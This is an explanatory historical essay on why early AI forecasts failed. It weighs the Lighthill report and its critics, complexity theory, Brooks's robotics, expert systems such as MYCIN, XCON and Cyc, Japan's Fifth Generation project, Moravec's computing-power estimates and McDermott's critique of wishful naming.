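McCarthy (1974) replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, dated 9 March 1974, that Lighthill's three categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how problem solving works, whether or not the results are useful and whether or not brains do it the same way. A chess player, for example, has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, which was why they used heuristics. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving.

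Lighthill offered as a standard for AI an automatic landing system for aircraft, built by conventional engineers, that failed less than once in ten million attempts. McCarthy replied that such a system gets the aircraft's exact position from radio signals and lands on a runway that somebody keeps clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip is a different problem, because the pilot has to find the strip by eye, tell it from a road and avoid the cows and potholes. AI was not ready to do that.

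After defending the field, McCarthy partly agreed that it had deserved the attack. He said too many researchers made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining which mechanism had made it possible. Others invented a general scheme, such as GPS, and believed that any knowledge and any skill would fit into it. McCarthy traced some of the failed forecasts to this belief. If the inventors had been right about their schemes, he wrote, they might have met their dates. On his account, Simon and Newell were mistaken in thinking they already had the central idea, more than they were careless about timing.

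Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, although their names appeared in Lighthill's acknowledgements. He compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, he argued, and wind tunnels are equipment for testing it. The Edinburgh robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. But Michie conceded that the theory was "at a primitive stage", which is close to Lighthill's complaint.

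The other three commentators disagreed about whether there was any such theory to find. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought there was, and wanted the letter B to stand for basic research. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, doubted that researchers would find many general principles about heuristics, though he named one. It applies to a program that looks for the shortest route by ranking each partial route by the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved that if the estimate is never too high, the program will find the shortest route without trying them all. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind, largely sided with Lighthill. He valued AI for what it could reveal about human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work.

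### Why the Council asked an outsider

The Council said it chose Lighthill because an outsider would be unbiased. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American computers, and that the Edinburgh department was quarrelling over equipment and administrative work.

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers, and his *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared. But Agar argues that the report also reflected Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that belief would have little patience for a robot that was neither useful nor a model of an animal. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in the 1960s, with automation at one end, the study of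 the brain at the other and a bridge between them. He concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's map, directly or indirectly.

Michie was still angry in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990). He stressed that the Council's own computing committee had already recommended more support for machine intelligence when the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, personally commissioned Lighthill. Michie also wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the Edinburgh robot, FREDDY, but did not want anyone to run or explain it, though in 1973 Michie had implied that Lighthill never asked to see the robot work. Lam answered in the same exchange, *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, that the choice of Lighthill followed normal British practice and that Lighthill was better qualified than most such appointees.

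These circumstances are a reason to check Lighthill's judgement against other evidence, but they do not make it wrong. Even Sutherland, who defended basic research, thought much British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories.

### What the NP-completeness results proved

Lighthill based his diagnosis on what researchers had told him and written. While he was working on it, mathematicians were developing a theory of which problems are hard. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the letters in a statement built with "and", "or" and "not" can each be set to true or false so that the whole statement is true. The Logic Theorist's problems were closely related, since a statement in this logic is a theorem exactly when no choice of true or false for its letters makes its negation true.

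With three letters there are eight combinations to try (2^3). With a hundred there are about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if someone supplies a combination that works, anyone can check it almost at once. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3.

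In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. The next year Richard Karp showed that satisfiability can be quickly translated into many other familiar problems, including several about routes and schedules. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A quick method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for solving all of them, and thousands of people had looked for one without success.

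These theorems imply less about AI than people often suppose. Cook and Karp left open whether a quick method exists. Even if none does, it follows only that every method is slow on some cases, which may be rare. A quick method always works when no part of a satisfiability problem links more than two letters. For random problems whose parts each link three letters, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that the hard cases cluster where there are about 4.3 parts for every letter. With far fewer parts, a solution is easy to find, and with far more, a contradiction usually appears sooner. Engineers now routinely check chip designs by solving satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of letters.

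A program may also not need the perfect answer. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is as hard as any NP-complete problem, but in 1976 Nicos Christofides published a quick method that finds a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided a detour is never shorter than the direct road. The theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't apply to chess on a standard 64-square board.

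The theory's most important limit in explaining the gap between forecast and result is that it doesn't show people have an advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that brains solve the hard cases quickly either. People can draw up timetables and plan journeys because the cases they meet are manageable or because a decent answer will do, and machines can benefit from both. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a three-unit neural network is NP-complete. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of connections, because they need a network that works well rather than a guarantee of the best one. So the combinatorial explosion was a sound reason to doubt exhaustive methods, but Sutherland was right that Lighthill could not know how far better heuristics would go.

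### Brooks and the wrong end of the problem

During the boom in expert systems, some researchers still thought AI needed new ideas. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, who led AI research at Yale, told Fortune magazine that the systems then on sale mostly used programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. According to the article, which Muehlhauser quotes, they thought truly significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. But cheaper computers had evidently been enough to make old ideas useful, which is a point against their view.

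Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the field had started with the wrong problems. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued from the history of life. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and human ancestors about 2.5 million years ago. Almost nine-tenths of the time since the first cells had therefore passed before insects appeared, and human ancestors have existed for less than a thousandth of it. Brooks inferred that moving about and sensing the world well enough to survive is the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those abilities exist.

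Brooks also explained why researchers had not noticed this. A program might contain the statement that a person can sit on a chair, but the programmer had already done the difficult work of reducing thousands of different objects, seen from any angle, to the single word "chair". He compared the researchers to engineers of the 1890s who travel forward in time, spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747, and go home to copy its seats without having learned how it flies.

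Shakey had used its camera to build a description of the room, made a plan from it, and then moved. Brooks's robots had no central description. One of the earliest had three layers of control, all running at once. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the top one sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and could override those below. If the top layer failed, the robot still wandered without bumping into people. Such robots operated in ordinary offices, which Shakey could not have done.

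Others had made parts of this argument before Brooks. In 1972 Sutherland defended robots by arguing that people did some of a program's work without noticing, and that only a machine with its own input from the real world would expose this. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. In 1971 the Edinburgh group had credited the psychologist Richard Gregory with a similar remark, that the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself.

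The cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks in the paper *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). A creature can react to an obstacle in front of it without any inner description, but a person planning next week's shopping must think about things that cannot be sensed at the time. Brooks was also open to the charge of the first-step fallacy, because nobody knew whether building a good artificial insect was a step towards building a machine with human intelligence. In 1993 he moved almost directly from insect-like robots to Cog, a humanoid robot that learned to reach for objects and turn a crank but never came near a small child's abilities. The approach did better commercially, and in 2002 a company he had helped to found launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

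In a 2001 article in Nature, Brooks asked why robots and computer simulations of life still fell so far short of living things. He suggested that researchers might have chosen the wrong settings, built systems that were too simple, or lacked computing power. He also took seriously the possibility that they were missing an idea nobody had yet imagined, which was close to McCarthy's view.

Brooks was right that perception and movement are harder to program than chess or logic. But his claim that machines would have to acquire perception and movement first has not held up. Large language models can converse and prove theorems without having had a body, while robots still do housework poorly.

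### Could anyone have known which idea was missing?

The claim that AI is missing a concept is hard to check, because anyone can make it about any program that fails and repeat it after the next advance. To make it testable, its proponents have to name something programs cannot do and predict that neither faster computers nor more hand-written facts will make them do it.

McCarthy came close to such a prediction for chess in his 1974 review, where he wrote that master-level play would probably have to wait until programs could use general patterns of position, as good players do. He also mentioned that he would lose £250 if programs had not improved enough by 1978, and he lost it when the international master David Levy beat the latest version of the Northwestern program. But in 1983 a machine called Belle, which examined about 160,000 positions a second, reached the rating of an American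 master mainly by searching. Master-level play therefore did not require the general patterns McCarthy had expected it to need. In 1997 he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have done if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. That is a reasonable complaint about the science, but it also shows how people can discount a success achieved without the idea they expected.

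The frame problem went the other way, since logicians largely found the concept and the gap remained.

A better candidate is a program's ability to acquire its own knowledge. Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when people had supplied the knowledge. Sutherland admitted that nobody could see how to make a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy agreed that the problem was unsolved, but said most researchers thought they first had to work out how to represent knowledge. Between 1972 and 1974, a critic of the field, a defender and one of its founders all described much the same gap, and later progress did depend on filling it. They were wrong, though, about how programs would gain this ability. Modern neural networks form their own representations as they learn, without anyone having first designed a general one.

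Some of the ideas AI needed already existed. Samuel's checkers program had been adjusting its own weights since the 1950s. In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described in his master's thesis the method of calculation on which back-propagation depends, but he was studying rounding errors. When McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed Einsteins, the thesis had been in a university library for seven years, but nobody had reason to look there for ideas about AI.

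In January 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would be generally recognized between 2023 and 2027, and that someone was already publishing papers about it. At the start of 2024 he decided that it had arrived in the form of large language models, which use a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. He was right about the date and right that the work already existed, but at the start of 2023 he had still thought the next big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

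## The view that programs lacked knowledge or computing power, not ideas

Ten years after McCarthy said that AI needed Einsteins, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in effect that it did not. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they made fun of colleagues who were looking for "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought". They thought that programs lacked knowledge. Researchers, in their view, already understood deduction, generalisation and analogy well enough, and intelligent behaviour required no "as-yet-unknown control structure".

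Hans Moravec, who had been McCarthy's student at Stanford, thought AI programs lacked computing power. A shortage of knowledge or computing power is easier to check than a missing idea, because anyone can count a program's rules or a computer's instructions per second. In the 1980s governments and companies spent heavily to supply more of both.

### What chemistry did for DENDRAL

Feigenbaum's favourite evidence was DENDRAL, the Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. A formula such as C20H43N gives the number of atoms of each kind but not how they connect, and millions of arrangements are possible. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many arrangements remained possible as the program used more of chemists' knowledge.

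| Source of knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives clues to each atom's surroundings | 1 |

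When only one structure is left, no search is needed. A machine 43 million times as fast might have achieved the same result by brute force, and Lenat and Feigenbaum thought someone might be able to build one by 1995. But in 1965 a programmer could already ask a chemist how to rule out the other structures.

The example slightly overstates the contribution of knowledge, because the last step, from more than a million structures to one, depended on a new measurement of the compound as well as on rules for interpreting it.

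They argued that faster hardware divides the time for a search by a fixed amount, while knowledge can slow the growth in the number of possibilities to search, as a good filter on moves does in chess. They made one exception for fixed targets, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough increase in speed could suffice, and Deep Blue's success ten years later confirmed this.

### How MYCIN reasoned, and how well it did

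MYCIN, Stanford's program for diagnosing infections, had about 500 rules. Under a typical rule, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a purple stain), is round, and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to find out. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the conditions of each. For the rule above, it needed the stain, the shape and the pattern of growth. If another rule could establish one of these, MYCIN tried that rule next. Otherwise it asked the doctor.

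The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). The instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* allow for doctors who are unsure of an answer, and a doctor could attach a certainty to it. If a doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the chains, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule with a strength of 0.4 also points to streptococcus, the certainty rises by 40 percent of the gap between 0.56 and 1, which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 ≈ 0.74. Once MYCIN had a list of likely organisms, it chose drugs to cover them.

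This reasoning is simple, and Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that parts of it were ad hoc. The simplicity helped their case, because if a program that reasoned so simply gave expert advice, the expertise had to be in its rules.

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections had encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the study was not blinded, so bias was possible, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). MYCIN and nine people each prescribed drugs for ten meningitis cases, and eight specialists judged the prescriptions without being told which came from the computer.

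The specialists found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65 percent of their judgements, or 52 out of 80. Five members of the Stanford medical faculty who specialised in infectious diseases scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and a medical student scored 30 percent.

MYCIN's lead over the best of the five specialists was two judgements out of 80, too small to show that it was better. The test does show that it was about as good as they were on these ten cases. That is a small sample, and the low scores overall suggest that the judges still disagreed a lot about treatment. Even so, a blinded comparison with specialists was a much stricter test than any of the famous programs of the 1960s had faced, apart from the game-playing programs.

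Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. To consult it, a doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, most of them about facts already in the patient's notes.

### XCON and its 59 attendants

The best commercial evidence came from R1, a program that configured orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and DEC called it XCON. A customer's order might leave out a cable or a power supply, or include parts that did not fit together. XCON reasoned forwards from the order, applying any rule whose conditions were met and adding or placing components until the configuration was complete.

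XCON's first release had 480 rules. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained how XCON had shortened deliveries by months. The famous saving of $40 million a year was DEC's own figure for XCON and a related system together.

XCON was probably exceptional. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. If the savings came from the systems in use, each saved about $100,000 a year on average. That may have been worthwhile, but it was far from the revolution investors were hoping for.

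The rules also needed constant updating because DEC kept changing its products. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, around half of which changed every year. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if each of them cost the company $150,000 a year, the total would have been under $9 million, which was less than DEC's own estimate of what the systems saved.

Few other companies could do the same. Haigh points out that firms bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it, when AI specialists were scarce and expensive. The market collapsed, while relational databases, which began at about the same time with similar links to universities, became standard in business.

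Feigenbaum was right that a program could reach a professional standard on a narrow task with a modest number of rules. He considered a few hundred enough, and XCON began with that many, but it needed thousands to keep up with a changing product line. This suggests that his estimate applies to building a system but not to keeping it in use.

### Cyc: common sense by hand

Specific knowledge does not help a program with a problem outside its specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. People also reach the limits of what they know, but they can fall back on more general knowledge, such as the difference between a car and a child. McCarthy had criticised MYCIN for much the same weakness, but he thought nobody yet understood how to represent common sense, whereas Lenat thought someone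 should type it in by hand.

Lenat had come to this view through two programs meant to make discoveries. The first, AM, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results and then stalled. Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had too little everyday knowledge to build on. In his view, a program learns faster the more it already knows, so people have to supply a large initial stock of knowledge by hand.

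He began doing this in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies. He named the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His team went through encyclopedia articles and recorded what the writers had assumed their readers already knew.

Two sentences that McCarthy had suggested illustrate the work involved: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. For a program to infer this, the team had to enter the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. To explain why anyone would pass the news on, they drew up a tree of human goals that included curiosity and showing off.

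Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia would take 150 person-years. Such a book has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day, 200 days a year. Each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles.

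By 1987 the estimate was about 200 person-years, $50 million and ten years, for a collection of just under a million entries. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote, "That's about all that people know!" They supported the number of entries with several rough calculations. Thirty thousand articles with 30 entries each make 900,000. Minsky had suggested that people store about four new items an hour, which makes 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21.

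Haigh reports a much larger original estimate of 2,000 person-years. This figure does not match the published plans of 1985 and 1987, but it is close to what the project eventually used.

Under the plan, staff would type in knowledge until Cyc had enough to learn faster by reading than from them. After perhaps another decade, it would have human breadth and depth of knowledge, and to go further it would have to do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum said that, of all their claims, they believed this timetable least strongly. Lenat later wrote that he had little expectation of success when he started the project, but did so because he could see no alternative.

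In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent a person-century of effort and entered about a million statements by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. One statement, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, is false during heart surgery, so the team had to divide the statements into contexts, each with its own assumptions. They also gave up certainty factors like MYCIN's in most cases, because dozens of people were making up decimals for hundreds of thousands of rules and nobody could keep the numbers consistent. Instead, Cyc treated a statement as true by default and weighed arguments for and against it.

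Lenat had roughly the million statements he wanted, about when he wanted them. He expected that in the mid-1990s Cyc would start learning by reading, and said he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

Cyc never made the switch to learning. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the project's total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project gained about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and, by these round numbers, about 15,000 after that. A program that had begun to learn quickly from books should have shown a far steeper rise.

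Cyc did lead to some useful software. By 1995 a prototype could find mistakes in personnel records, such as one that showed an employee being hired before he was born. When MCC began to break up, the project moved to a private company, which found enough paying customers to survive. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered the technology ready for use after 31 years of work. Its known commercial uses were mostly combining databases and retrieving information, which more ordinary software could also do.

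Haigh suggests that Cyc fell short partly because nobody could develop a single consistent body of knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had written in 1987 that overall consistency was unnecessary and probably impossible, and Cyc's contexts allowed for inconsistency between them. A more likely reason is that reading takes more than a stock of facts and some general rules of inference. If so, existing methods were inadequate. Lenat's supporters could say that 30 million rules is still too few, but then his estimate of what people know was too low by a factor of at least thirty, and nobody knows how many more rules Cyc would need.

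Cyc's failure is good evidence against the claim that existing methods would be enough once programs had a million hand-written entries. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that programs need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, because Cyc tested only one way of supplying that knowledge.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government tried to supply knowledge and computing power together. In 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, reports that the project was planned to run for ten years, in three phases, with $500 million in funding. The planners had consulted Feigenbaum and other Western researchers and based the project loosely on expert systems.

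The Japanese machines were to have logical inference as their basic operation, instead of the arithmetic that ordinary computers are built to do, with many processors working at once. The target was between 100 million and one billion inferences a second, when existing computers performed tens of thousands. The planners also hoped for programs that understood speech and pictures, and for a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90 percent of the work, with people doing the rest.

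Feigenbaum made the boldest forecast about the project, in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important than natural resources, and that Japan meant to lead the new industry and so become the world's dominant industrial power. They warned that the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Yet Garvey found that the plan included no commercial products. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher at MIT who had become a critic of the field, pointed out in his review of the book that, according to Simon and Newell, what the Japanese now hoped to achieve had been close at hand a quarter of a century earlier.

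When the main project ended in 1992, its largest machines had hundreds of processors and could perform more than 100 million inferences a second. That met the lower end of the target and was a feat of engineering. But the project had not produced machines that could converse or translate as planned. The ministry offered the software free, but few companies wanted it. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy special hardware for logic. Japan did not come to dominate the computer industry.

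This result was discouraging for anyone who believed that symbolic AI mainly needed faster inference. Inference had become more than a thousand times faster, but the programs were still narrow. A supporter of Lenat could correctly answer that the machines had very little common sense to reason with. But Cyc, which had a great deal of common sense and ran on fairly ordinary computers, did not take off either.

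### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec's view of computing power came from trying to make a robot see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s the Stanford laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, and that doing the job of the whole nervous system was obviously much further out of reach. McCarthy, his adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theory was missing. Papert had criticised Dreyfus for ignoring what much larger computers might do, and Moravec tried to calculate how large they would have to be.

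He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
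2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so it would take a billion instructions a second to match the retina. Engineers write this as 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second.
3. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, around 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, for the whole brain.

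The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that a piece of brain does as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. The ratio is also uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. Comparing neurons instead of volume would reduce the ratio to 1,000, since he gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. This would lower the estimate from 100 trillion instructions a second to one trillion.

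A hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the predicted date for matching hardware by only about seven to ten years, provided computers keep improving at a similar rate. Moravec thought that their performance was doubling every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes less than seven years. If each doubling takes 18 months, it takes about ten.

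Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had not measured that fraction independently, and a tenth or a thousandth might have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds very little support for his estimate.

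His forecasts changed as the estimate grew and the likely sources of money disappeared.

| Date | Instructions per second to match the brain | When the hardware would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
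| 1988 | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030, for $1,000 |

Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec made his target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price. His predicted date hardly moved because the cost of computing had been falling faster than he expected. This hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could perform about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite equivalent to the instructions Moravec counted.

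He expected intelligence to come later than the hardware. In Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, robots start to rival human intelligence only by 2050.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also attributed the slow progress up to 1990 to the limited computing power available to individual AI programs. That power had stayed close to one MIPS, although general computer power had grown about a hundred-thousandfold since 1960, because laboratories used the improvement to buy cheaper computers, and more of them. In the 1970s a machine of roughly that speed cost about a million dollars. In the early 1980s many groups bought one for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade a researcher could have a private workstation for $10,000.

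Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their fastest machines for the publicity. Programs improved most steadily at chess, which is consistent with the view that other programs lacked computing power. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period programs became much better at reading print, recognising speech and driving.

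Moravec himself describes how methods changed as machines became faster. At one MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had too many settings for a programmer to adjust, and those that learned their settings performed better. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a speech recogniser, Sphinx II, on a 15-MIPS workstation with additional signal-processing circuits worth 100 MIPS. Its word detectors were trained on hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Sphinx II needed both the faster hardware and the training, because a one-MIPS machine could not have run it and hand-written rules would not have done the same job on a faster machine.

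Lenat had found that Eurisko ran short of knowledge rather than computer time, which seems to contradict Moravec's experience, but the two were working on different tasks. Eurisko manipulated symbols that people had prepared, while Moravec's robots had to process raw images. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that their principle might not apply to perception and movement.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

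In 1983 DARPA began a large programme called the Strategic Computing Initiative. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that DARPA based it on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers improved. To speed up that improvement, the programme also paid for research on microelectronics and on computers with very large numbers of processors.

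DARPA chose a self-driving land vehicle as a test case because it would need vision, planning and fast computing together. At its best, the vehicle could follow a test road near Denver at up to about 20 kilometres an hour. Changes in the light and shadows across the road caused it to make errors, and it was far from being able to drive itself across a battlefield. DARPA ended the project at the end of 1987. When Drew McDermott warned of an AI winter in 1984, his worst case had included the failure of autonomous vehicles.

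Despite its failures, the programme did well in speech recognition, and research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later self-driving cars. Federal budget cuts also contributed to the programme's decline, so the vehicle project did not end for technical reasons alone. DARPA then moved its computing money towards large numerical calculations.

When DARPA's planners set their timetable, they assumed that computer vision was close to practical use. Five years of generously funded work showed that it was not, at least on the computers available.

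The machines of the period do not refute Moravec, because they were all much slower than his estimates for the brain. Research robots in 1987 still ran at about one million instructions per second, one ten-millionth of his 1988 estimate. A supercomputer of 1990 could do about a billion calculations a second, which was 10,000 times too slow. The Fifth Generation machines of 1992 came closer, at 100 million logical inferences a second. Each inference takes 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so this speed is equivalent to 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. That is at most a hundredth of Moravec's 1988 estimate and a thousandth of his 1998 estimate.

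Moravec estimated that following a road takes about 100 MIPS, far less computing power than matching a whole brain. Expensive workstations reached that speed in the mid-1990s. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for about 98 percent of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA had given up on its own vehicle in 1987, when a typical research computer ran at about 1 MIPS.

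## The view that the gap came from how results were named, shown and funded

On another view, the programs did about as well as anyone should have expected, and the gap between forecast and result came from how researchers described, demonstrated and promoted them. Drew McDermott's complaints in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) support this view. He made fun of three bad habits that he thought were damaging AI's credibility, and admitted to all three.

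### Names that promise too much

Programmers can name the parts of a program anything they like, because the computer treats a name only as a label. McDermott noticed that AI researchers tended to name a part after what they hoped it would do, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021) quotes his main example at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

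An invented program with three steps shows the effect.

| With the programmer's names | With the names removed |
|---|---|
| To UNDERSTAND a sentence: | To run G0034 on a string of letters: |
| 1. Look for an EMOTION in the sentence. | 1. Look for an item from list G0035 in the string. |
| 2. If there is one, store it as the speaker's FEELING. | 2. If there is one, copy it to G0036. |
| 3. SYMPATHISE with the speaker's FEELING. | 3. Print phrase G0037, followed by G0036. |

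Suppose the list contains "sad", "angry" and "lonely", and the phrase is "I am sorry that you are". If someone types "I was sad until you rang", both versions print "I am sorry that you are sad". This looks like a small misunderstanding that a better UNDERSTAND routine would avoid when the program uses the names on the left. The names on the right show that the program is just copying a word, and few people would expect a slightly longer version to hold a conversation.

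McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. Many programs of the time recorded facts as labelled links, such as one stating that happiness is a state of mind. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes his suggestion to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The entry then states only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". A program told that every G1073 is temporary can still infer that happiness is temporary, but the Logic Theorist could reason about p in the same way.

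This test cannot show that a program doesn't understand English. A program runs the same way whatever its parts are called, and nerve cells have no labels either, so a program that really understood English would look just as meaningless after renaming. Renaming only removes a bad reason for being impressed, and the program can still be judged on its performance. Some programs did well by that standard. The specialists who compared MYCIN with doctors judged blind, so no name could have influenced them.

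McDermott thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and proposed calling it LFGNS, for "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". The program solved a handful of small puzzles, which would be a good record for a program with that more modest name.

### Programs that nobody had written

McDermott also complained about results from programs that did not exist. Ireson-Paine's short review *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which borrows McDermott's title, summarizes his description of a researcher who writes version I of a program, identifies its faults, and then acts as though this were the same as having written version II. McDermott headed the section "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented", the kind of sentence with which researchers admitted this in AI papers.

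This habit can slow research as well as mislead readers. If a problem appears solved, others have less reason to work on it, and version II may never be built.

Finally, McDermott criticized the belief that many difficulties would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in English. The parts would then need to interpret English, which raises other hard questions. For example, if a barn burns down and its owner rebuilds it, the program has to determine whether "the barn" still refers to the same thing.

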